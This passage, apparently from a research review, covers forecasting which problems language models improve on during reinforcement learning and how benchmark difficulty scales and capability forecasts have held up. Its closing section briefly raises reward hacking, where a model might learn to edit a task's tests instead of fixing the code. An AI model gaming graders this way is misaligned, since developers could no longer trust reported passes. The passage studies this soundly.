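Base pass rate, which many training pipelines use to choose problems, was among the weakest predictors of how much a problem would gain from training. The count of unlikely tokens predicted gains well for R1-Distill but hardly at all for Qwen-Math. Combining all the signals worked no better than using the larger model's pass rate alone. The best signals captured 30% and 24% of the explainable variance in gains, about half the share they captured in final accuracy.

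Duan also examined 192 problems that R1-Distill solved in 10% to 50% of attempts. The ceiling there was 0.95, but base pass rate correlated with gain at only 0.11. This is close to a direct test of the logistic formula, because with the same Δ for every problem, the formula ranks problems by starting pass rate alone. For a run that adds at most one logit, it predicts larger gains for higher starting rates over most of this range.

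The wording of a problem was even less useful. A language model labelled each R1-Distill problem's topic, number of solution steps, amount of computation, need for a key insight and several other features. A forecast from all the labels captured 2% of the explainable variance. Ge and colleagues had more success with similar ratings, but they were predicting the difficulty of software tasks rather than gains from training. Duan's problems are also all hard for the base model, which leaves less variation in difficulty for such labels to explain.

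### Gains in an existing checkpoint

If runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same problems, an old run should help forecast a new one. Duan held out each run in turn and compared several forecasts of its gains, including one that used the gains of a single checkpoint of unrelated origin.

| Forecast of a held-out run's gains | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| One existing checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.34 |
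| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| All advance signals combined | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The checkpoint beat the combined signals for 17 of the 18 runs, even though Duan had fitted the combination to the held-out run's own gains (with cross-validation), an advantage no real forecaster would have. The larger model's pass rate predicts less well here than in the previous table because a single run's gains are noisier than an average.

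Part of the checkpoint's lead comes from the shared baseline. With separate base attempts, its correlation on R1-Distill fell to 0.37, still higher than the 0.28 for both the best base-model signal and the larger model. On Qwen-Math it was 0.28, compared with 0.16 for the best base-model signal and 0.21 for the larger model.

Using more checkpoints improves forecasts up to a point. On R1-Distill, the correlation rose from 0.54 with one other run to 0.62 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.67 with seven, though some of those runs were closely related to the one being forecast. Checkpoints also differ a lot in how typical their gains are. The gains of ProRL, a very long run, accounted for 63% of the explainable variance in the average of the other seven runs, while those of Open-RS3 accounted for 16%.

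This evidence all comes from small models answering mathematics questions. Programming tasks can take hundreds of steps and depend on tools, and there may be fewer problems that a large model solves only rarely. The pattern could plausibly hold for the developer's five hundred tasks, but we can't confirm that from Duan's data.

### One difficulty number for every model

The two base models improved on different problems. Duan looked at 152 problems that both models solved at least once but in no more than half of their attempts. On these problems, the correlation between R1-Distill's average gains and Qwen-Math's was only 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42), even though runs from the same base model agreed closely, with ceilings of 0.90 and 0.91.

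This counts against forecasting gains with item response theory, although Duan didn't fit an IRT model and the argument here is an inference. A one-parameter scale gives each problem a single difficulty for all models. Dividing 0.25 by the two ceilings corrects for noise and gives a correlation of about 0.31. If other base models agree with each other about as little as these two, and one common factor accounts for that agreement, the factor would explain about 31% of the predictable variation in each model's gains, and no shared difficulty number could do better on average. Given the interval around 0.25, this limit could be anywhere from 11% to 51%.

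The estimate comes from one pair of models with very different histories, and two successive models from the same developer might agree more. With only two models, a shared number for each problem could also do better by averaging their gains. A difficulty scale can rank problems differently for two models, because the problem with the largest expected gain depends on the model's ability. This helps little here, because both models started at or below 50% on all 152 problems, and in that range the formula mostly predicts larger gains on easier problems.

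No published study seems to have tested whether fitted IRT difficulties predict gains from reinforcement learning. The closest study, by Kordi and colleagues, used supervised fine-tuning and compared groups of problems instead of forecasting the gain on each one.

*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) uses an IRT-style model during reinforcement learning. The IRT-style model gives the language model 32 abilities, derived from embeddings of the problems, and gives each problem its own difficulty. After each training step, the results on 256 problems update the abilities, which changes the predicted pass rate of every other problem that draws on them. The difficulties change much more slowly. In one run, pass rates drifted within about 100 steps, while the order of problems within a subject stayed similar for hundreds of steps.

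Like GPS, FADE predicts current pass rates, so it doesn't test forecasts made before training. A stable ranking of problems by pass rate doesn't make gains predictable either, because a problem that starts at 20% can rise to 25% or 50% and still rank between problems at 10% and 60%.

### Equal starts, different results

The logistic formula also gives the same forecast for any two problems that start at the same pass rate. *RLVR Is a Kernel, Not a Function*, the first version of the work by Yang that supplied the two AIME problems described earlier, tested this assumption. If pass rate after training were a function of pass rate before it, problems that started at the same rate would also end at the same rate, apart from sampling luck. A kernel instead assigns a range of possible final pass rates to each starting rate.

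Yang fitted the best single rising curve to the pass rates before and after training. He then split each problem's attempts into two halves and checked whether problems above the curve in one half were also above it in the other. For ProRL, the distances from the curve had a correlation of 0.89 between halves. About 38% of problems lay outside a range that should have contained 95% of them if only chance were involved. The single curve failed in all 20 datasets, including some with code problems and one with supervised fine-tuning.

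Both halves came from the same trained model, so Yang's test can't show whether another run would produce the same differences. Duan's runs from separate groups suggest that another run would partly reproduce them.

Yang also derived a formula for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that explains how equal starts can lead to different results:

log-odds after = (1/τ) × log-odds before + h + 1/λ

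Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, and τ controls how much training favours outputs that were already probable. If τ is 1, h is zero for every problem, and training adds 1/λ to every problem's log-odds. This 1/λ is the single Δ of the logistic formula. If τ is below 1, h varies between problems. It is strongly negative when most of the base model's wrong solutions make the same mistake, because training then makes that mistake more common.

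The trained models' errors fit this account. On 33 of 1,060 problems, ProRL failed all 128 attempts, although its base model had succeeded at least once. Another trained model, DeepScaleR, also had 33 such problems. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the trained models' attempts on these problems, compared with 32% on other problems of similar difficulty. In half the cases, that answer was already the base model's most common wrong answer.

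Some of these failures may be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem is still 1 in 128, it has a 37% chance of failing all 128 new attempts. But in a separate evaluation of ProRL, 13 of 22 such problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. On nine of the most persistent problems, the model reached a right answer only 17% of the time when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

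Before training, a developer could measure how concentrated a base model's wrong answers are, using the same attempts that establish the pass rate. Duan's signals didn't include this measure, so its value as a forecast is unknown.

### Problems that resist training

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many hard problems that models still rarely solved after training, even though they had found correct solutions during the run. A forecaster might expect improvement on such problems, since correct solutions give training something to reinforce. The paper calls a problem hard if the model solved it in under 10% of attempts before training, and unlearnable if the model found at least one correct solution during the run but still solved it in under 10% of 32 attempts at the end. The researchers trained each model three times and kept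 only the problems that fell into the same group every time.

| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct attempt in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

A shortage of correct attempts doesn't explain the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. Chen and colleagues reused old successes so that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one correct solution, and the gap remained. Larger groups and fine-tuning on another model's correct solutions didn't close it either. The base model also gave similar probabilities to its own correct solutions on both kinds of problem, which is further evidence that such probabilities are a poor guide to gain.

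They suggest that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly. Training updates from these problems pointed in different directions from updates from other problems, so progress elsewhere would not carry over to them. The model's written reasoning was also often wrong even when the final answer was right.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with the smallest model and five training runs. The "unlearnable" problems improved at roughly a third of the rate of the learnable ones. This difference in speed was much more stable than which problems counted as unlearnable. Applied across all five runs, the published rule selected 74 of the 292 candidates, and a small change to how it combined the runs raised the number to 228. The easy problems' training updates were 2.3 times as similar to each other as the unlearnable problems'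 updates were, but part of this gap came from unequal sample sizes, since hard problems have fewer correct solutions to average. With equal numbers of solutions, the ratio fell to 1.5.

### How many attempts a difficulty label needs

Much of this instability comes from counting successes in small samples. Suppose a developer labels a task hard if the model succeeds on at most 10% of eight attempts, which means none. A task with a true pass rate of 15% gets the label 27% of the time, and a task with a true pass rate of 5% doesn't get it 34% of the time.

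Chakma and colleagues measured how much two sets of labels overlap when only the sampled attempts differ. They divided the number of problems labelled hard both times by the number labelled hard at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the 128 attempts used to fit the method. Chakma and colleagues tested the method by predicting agreement at 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data. They predicted 0.81 and 0.84, and measured 0.85 and 0.87. The required numbers depend on how many problems are close to the threshold, so another benchmark would need its own calculation.

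Pooling attempts is better than combining several small tests. Labels agreed at 0.88 when all 128 attempts were counted together, and at 0.79 when a problem had to count as hard in each of four batches of 32.

Noisy labels may do little damage to training. Chakma and colleagues removed problems under two versions of the rule. One version discarded over five times as much usable training signal as the other, but final accuracy differed by less than a point. Noise is a bigger problem for forecasts of individual problems, because a noisy baseline can show gains that did not happen. A task with a true pass rate of 10% fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. A developer who records its pass rate as zero will later see an apparent gain of about 10 points even if training had no effect. The baseline for measuring gains should therefore come from different attempts than those used to select hard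 tasks.

### Short probe runs

A base model that nobody has trained before has no earlier checkpoints. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, propose making one. Their method, TrajVal, trains the base model on a small random sample of the problems, then measures the pass rate on every problem before and after. It uses the result to choose problems for the main run, with the score

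score = (1 − pass rate before) × gain in the probe run

and a score of zero for problems that got worse. A problem that rises from 20% to 30% scores 0.08, and one that rises from 80% to 90% scores 0.02.

To test whether such results repeat, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on two samples of 512 problems, 256 of which appeared in both. They sorted the shared problems into six types of learning curve. The two runs agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Combining the types into learnable and not learnable raised kappa to 0.88. However, one of the six types consists of problems the model almost always solves from the start, and another consists of problems it still almost never solves at the end. These two types made up 58% of the full set of 2,048 problems. The agreement therefore partly reflects how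 often the model solves each problem, which is easier to predict than how much it improves.

In a second test, Zhou and colleagues divided problems with matching starting pass rates into halves with high and low gains in the probe run, then trained new copies of the model on each half. For mathematics, training on the high-gain half gave higher average benchmark accuracy over the run, at 35.5% versus 33.8% when the training problems were the hardest, 36.8% versus 34.5% for the middle group, and 38.1% versus 35.9% for the easiest. The high-gain half also did better in all three groups of logic puzzles. The probe run therefore contains information beyond the starting pass rate, but this test measures how useful a problem is for training, not how much the model will improve on it.

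When problems were chosen by TrajVal's score, the main run matched the best mathematics accuracy of random selection in 66% of the steps for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 60% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The probe run takes a lot of compute even though it uses only 3% of the problems, because it goes through them 20 times. That makes 10,240 visits, compared with 17,398 in the main mathematics run. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking was mostly settled after 14 passes, so stopping there would save some of that compute. The probe run is easier to justify if the main run is much longer or if several runs can share the result.

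Scores from one model also worked for others. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 66% of the steps with scores from the smaller Qwen model and 84% with scores from a Llama model. This fits Duan's finding that gains depend heavily on the base model.

### Forecasting the next run

If the developer already has a checkpoint trained from the same base model, the best-supported procedure, which Duan recommends, is to run both models a few dozen times on each task of interest and rank the tasks by the checkpoint's gain over the base model. Both models need the same grader and token limit. If several checkpoints exist, averaging their gains should help.

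Suppose the checkpoint raised task B from 20% to 30%, and another task from 20% to 21%. The logistic formula predicts the same gain for both because both started at 20%, but B ranks higher based on the checkpoint's gains. The new run's gain on B will probably be closer to the average, since only about a third of the variation in one run's gains carried over to other runs in Duan's data. If the average gain was 4 points, B's gain of 10 was 6 above average, so a sensible forecast for the next run is about 4 + 6/3 = 6 points.

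If the base model is new, checkpoints from an older one are a poor substitute. The pass rate of a larger model from the same family is the best predictor available before training, accounting for about a quarter to a third of the explainable variance, but a developer training its largest model has no larger model to use. The developer can instead do a pilot run on a few hundred randomly chosen tasks and treat the pilot model as the existing checkpoint. This combines the results of Zhou and Duan in a way that neither tested, so it would be wise to save the pilot's forecasts and score them against the full run.

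Neither procedure has been shown to work for tasks with no successes, such as task C. The first step for these tasks is to make more attempts. Chakma and colleagues found 218 problems that their model had failed to solve throughout at least one training run. In 128 later attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. If the base model still fails every time, a success by the pilot checkpoint would be the first direct evidence that training can help.

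## How difficulty scales have done as forecasts of frontier models

Duan's eighteen runs all started from models with 1.5 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat that test on the strongest models, because AI companies rarely publish results on the same problems from before and after a training run. Outsiders can instead fit a scale to the benchmark scores of released models, extend its trend, and compare the forecast with later releases. These forecasts are of a model's performance level rather than its gain from training, and a new model usually differs from the last one in much more than its reinforcement learning. But some forecasters published dated predictions in advance, and one test period includes the release of the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

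### One scale for whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, which fill about a fifth of the table. The formula is the two-parameter model described earlier, applied to average scores instead of single tasks:

score = s(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks has a small α, because its scores rise slowly as models improve. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2.3 and α = 3, the formula gives them scores of 19% and 74%.

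Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through the scores of a third model that was tested on some of the benchmarks used for each. This allows comparisons across many years, although individual benchmarks often become too easy within a year or two.

The fit reproduces scores on most benchmarks reasonably well. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 among benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 among those with more than 40. The errors depend partly on which company developed the model. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. A forecast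 that uses only a model's overall capability would make similar errors on each company's next model.

The data on the hardest benchmarks, like the data on task C (the broken compiler), come from the flat bottom of the curve, because few models have scored well on the newest ones. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, the group introduced the index in October 2025 and requires at least four benchmark scores per model. The index rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

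### From capability to working time

A capability of 2.65 is hard to interpret by itself, so Ho and colleagues translated the scale into time horizons. METR, whose tasks also anchored BRIDGE, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time required for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and more of the shorter ones. The time horizon is therefore also a position on a difficulty scale, with difficulty measured in human working time.

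Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used the rest to check it. The result, in minutes, was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85 on the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores.

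An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors for individual models. The formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a time horizon of 8 minutes and GPT-5 one of 181 minutes, a 22-fold increase. METR's measurements, as listed by Epoch AI, were 19 and 137 minutes, a 7-fold increase. Some of this gap may exist because the capability score is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while METR tested it at medium. But a forecaster who predicts next year's capability well could still be wrong about the corresponding time horizon by a factor of two or three.

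### The trend that broke in September 2024

A difficulty scale doesn't show how fast models will improve, so the forecaster has to take the rate from the past trend. That rate may be wrong if developers start training in a new way.

Ho and colleagues tested a forecast from the start of September 2024. They drew a straight line through the capabilities of the models that had set records by then and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Ho and colleagues chose the start date because it was the worst case, so the test doesn't indicate how large such errors usually are.

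The miss looks larger on the ECI. Epoch AI used data from September 1, 2026 to fit separate lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning models improved by 14 points per year and the others by 6. Extended to August 2025, the line for models without reasoning reaches about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. The difference is almost two years of progress at 6 points per year. This suggests that whether "slightly" is accurate depends on which line the forecaster extends, although it isn't a proper backtest because the line includes some models released after September 2024.

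Three analyses found that progress roughly doubled in speed, though they put the change at different times:

| Analysis | Earlier rate per year | Later rate per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8 points | 15 points | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points | 14 points | Separate lines for reasoning models and others |

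The April dates count against the view that reasoning models caused the acceleration, because they fall five months before the first of those models. In the second analysis, the 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI describes the acceleration and the arrival of reasoning models as roughly coinciding. The gap may arise because this analysis forced the two lines to meet. Such a model can't represent a sudden jump in September, so it may fit the jump by starting the steeper line earlier.

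A change in the trend takes a while to recognise, even after it has happened. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, it wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The scale can therefore help a forecaster notice a new trend fairly early, but it gave no warning of this one.

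### Scoring the forecast for 2026

Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and they also forecast capability through October 2028 by extending this rate. Enough time has passed for a first check of the forecast, which requires converting it into ECI points.

The two fixed models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit is about 23.8 points and a rise of 0.55 units is about 13 points. The conversion also works for other models. It gives 146.7 for OpenAI's o3, which has an index score of 147.1, and 125.0 for the original GPT-4, which has 126.2.

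In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, at 153 points. Adding 13 gives a forecast of about 166 for November 2026, or 164 to 169 using the ends of the interval. In the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, the highest score was 162.5, by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

In June, that score was about two points above the forecast line. No later model in the data beat it, and by September 1 the line had risen to about a point above the score. The forecast was close up to that date, but the data cover only about nine months of its three years. The interval of 164 to 169 covers only the uncertainty in the average rate, not the scatter of individual models around the trend, so a new record could easily fall outside it even if the rate were right.

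Epoch AI's more recent line, which allows for scatter, projected 168.0 for November 12, 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. The converted forecast of about 166 falls inside that interval, which is almost twice as wide as the converted one.

This scoring is only illustrative, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive. In the analysis with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. By September 2026 they had 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. Revisions of about a point are as large as the gap between the record and the forecast line on September 1, so they could change whether a close forecast counts as too high or too low. Any forecast registered on the index should therefore state which version it refers to.

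### Eight curves and four measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress. The simplest was a single straight line. The others included a line with one bend, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. Another, the "reasoning split", used one straight line for reasoning models and a second for the rest.

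The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The mathematics index is a true IRT scale, fitted to results on individual questions.

The researchers tested each curve on models released after the ones it was fitted to, as in real forecasting. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024, then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. To check whether the winner was lucky, they left out one observation at a time (or a block of data when they used daily values) and counted how often another curve beat it.

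Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best on three of the four measures. The first reasoning models jumped above the old line, and progress after that was two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves came close on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters for long forecasts, because an exponential and a pair of lines can agree for six months and differ greatly after three years.

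The result is also less encouraging for forecasters than a win in cross-validation usually is. Someone making a forecast in the summer of 2024 could not have used the reasoning split, because there were no public reasoning models to fit the second line to. The researchers included this curve because they already knew what had happened. The comparison supports the view that progress sped up and that forecasters should start a new line when training methods change, but it doesn't offer a way to predict the next such change.

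WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line fitted it best, with no sign of acceleration.

### Tasks that a program can check

Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

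If this is right, a forecaster needs to know whether a program can grade each task, as well as how difficult the task is. Task B, the slow sorting routine, comes with tests and a timer. Suppose task F is to write a memo that persuades a team to adopt the new routine, and the newest model succeeds 20% of the time on each task. The logistic formula predicts the same gain for both because they have the same difficulty. But a program can grade only B, so RLVR can train the model directly on tasks like B and has no reliable reward for tasks like F.

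One could add this information to the formula:

log-odds of success = θ + γv − b

Here v is 1 if a program can grade the task and 0 if not, and γ is the extra ability that models have on gradable tasks. Suppose γ starts at 0, and a training run adds 0.5 to θ and 1 to γ. The pass rate then rises from 20% to 53% on B but only to 29% on F. These numbers are invented, and no published study seems to have estimated γ for frontier models. γ could also vary between gradable tasks, since some graders are much easier to build or harder to fool than others.

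The evidence for the idea is still thin. None of the four measures consists of tasks that are hard to check, so the study has nothing to compare the gradable ones with. WeirdML did not accelerate, but it can't serve as the comparison because its results are classification accuracies, which a program can easily calculate. Epoch AI suggests that it did not accelerate because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, being checkable may make fast progress possible, but developers also have to train on similar tasks.

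Other explanations are possible. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. Within the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning after pre-training, let models generate reasoning before answering, and spent more computing power on each answer. A model given ten times as many tokens to think may do better on hard mathematics without further training. Release dates can't separate the effects of these changes, because the same models usually had all three.

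A direct test would take tasks of equal fitted difficulty from before September 2024, have people label which ones a program could have graded, and compare how much later models improved on each group. Models would need the same token limits on both groups, and graders would have to apply the same standard over the years to the tasks a program couldn't grade. Human graders might become stricter as models improve, which would make progress on those tasks look slower than it was.

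### Three forecasts for AI agents

The ECI forecasts describe general capability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on three specific benchmarks, and outcomes are now available for all three.

Their method has two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, using a straight line fitted to the best models. The second predicts the benchmark score from that rating, using an S-shaped curve. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the better one. An Elo rating is also a kind of ability estimate, since the chance that one model beats another depends on the gap between their ratings.

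Pimpale and colleagues first tested six methods on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to earlier models and used it to predict how well the best later models would perform. The table gives the typical error as a root mean square, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

| Intermediate step | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
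| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Main component of benchmark scores | 0.082 | 0.105 |

For forecasts based on release dates, predicting a measure of general ability first and then benchmark scores from it reduced the error by about a quarter to a third compared with extending each benchmark's own trend. This is useful evidence that an ability scale improves on the simplest baseline. However, the test included few record-setting models, some test periods lasted only two months, and using Elo as the ability measure made forecasts based on compute much worse.

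For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, because most frontier models have both. Where they could, they made a "low-elicitation" forecast for a model in a simple scaffold and a "high-elicitation" forecast for one in the best publicly known set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold but 62% in the best public one.

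Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed online around the start of that year. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts are for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
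| Cybench (security challenges) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes are best scores, so they should be compared with the high-elicitation forecasts. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, where the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, the forecast of 0.73 was far too low, though it was for models with little elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 1 around December 2026, but it did about a year earlier. That is still within their 95% interval, but the interval was so wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, that the outcome was likely to fall within it.

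The survey did about as well as the statistical method on the first two benchmarks and much better on the third. Some participants had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model with a much higher SWE-bench Verified score. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too cautious because it didn't account for models that reason at length. The Cybench and RE-Bench results fit that warning, but the SWE-bench Verified result doesn't.

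The outcomes have problems too. Claude Opus 4.5's Cybench score is based on the 39 of 40 tasks that Anthropic had set up, of which it solved 32. The RE-Bench score covers only five of that benchmark's seven tasks. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful test. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody can tell whether a benchmark without these flaws would have given a score closer to 87% or further from it.

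Labels such as "too high" or "too low" also need some care when a benchmark is nearly exhausted, because small errors in score near the maximum can correspond to large errors in ability. Epoch AI notes that 87% of the SWE-bench Verified problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested, so a forecast of 87% was close to the practical maximum at the time. On the logistic scale, the gap between 81% and 87% is about 0.45 logits, compared with about 0.24 between 50% and 56%.

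### Forecasts by judgement

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the same survey. In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts for the end of that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra started from the fitted trends and adjusted them by judgement, so the forecasts can be compared with the trends alone.

The adjustments were small. Cotra's median forecast for the best ECI score was 169. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points per year, so extending that trend in a straight line would have given almost the same number. By September 1, the best score was 162.5, and Epoch AI's trend line pointed to about 170 at the end of the year.

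Cotra predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because the more recent trend might be faster. In March 2026, Cotra judged this forecast much too low in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with almost 5 for the previous best model. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

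That guess may be impossible to score. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of the long tasks also had estimated rather than measured human times. The difficulty scale has too few tasks at the top, so it can hardly distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

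Planned Obsolescence also questions whether human working time will remain a good measure of difficulty at long horizons. People can divide a month of software work among several workers, but it is nearly impossible to divide an hour spent on one bug. If AI agents learn to divide work in the same way, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might also make progress on much larger projects. A task that takes one person a year might then be little harder than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each.

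Cotra also made ten forecasts about concrete tasks. Five were tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five were harder versions with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them:

| Area | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player: not done |
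| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a game as good as some respected ones: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

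Overall, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. This fits the suggestion that AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to check, since a proof checker can verify a proof but no equivalent program exists for judging a wedding. The support is weak because each area had only two tasks. Cotra scored the forecasts with help from two AI models, and notes that the tasks were partly chosen because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

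Forecasts based on judgement can err in either direction. Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey for 2025, then underestimated progress for 2026. This is a reason not to correct next year's forecast simply by adding last year's error.

### How much evidence the forecasts rest on

The public record contains less independent evidence than the number of published scores suggests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 62 selected AI systems, using records up to August 12, 2026. Costa had planned to forecast capability from training compute but found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models had compute estimates but no time horizon. Most of the 27 closed models had time horizons, but 19 had no compute estimate.

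The figure of seven depends on the sample, which Costa says is not a complete catalogue. Epoch AI's older analysis lists 15 models with both numbers, including open-weight ones such as DeepSeek-R1, although some of its compute figures are rough estimates. Fifteen models is still a small sample, and it spans six years in which training methods changed a great deal.

The results also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. These share tasks, procedures and a statistical model, so they can't count as 52 independent confirmations of a trend. For instance, an error in how METR estimates the human time for long tasks would affect the results for every recent model.

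Benchmarks also change. METR has revised its test, and Costa compared the old and new horizons of seven models. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without a correction could mistake part of this difference for faster progress.

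Seven models are too few to estimate the correction precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would require about 31 models measured on both versions. Costa recommends that every dated forecast state the benchmark version, scaffold and computing budget it refers to, how the forecaster linked different versions, and how it will be scored.

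## Where hacking appears as honest work gets harder

The difficulty scales described so far count every pass as a solution, but a flawed grader also passes exploits, and a task that is hard to solve may be easy to cheat on. In task C, the developer's newest model could learn to repair the compiler or to edit its tests. Which one it learns probably depends on how hard the repair is and how hard the flaw is to find and use.

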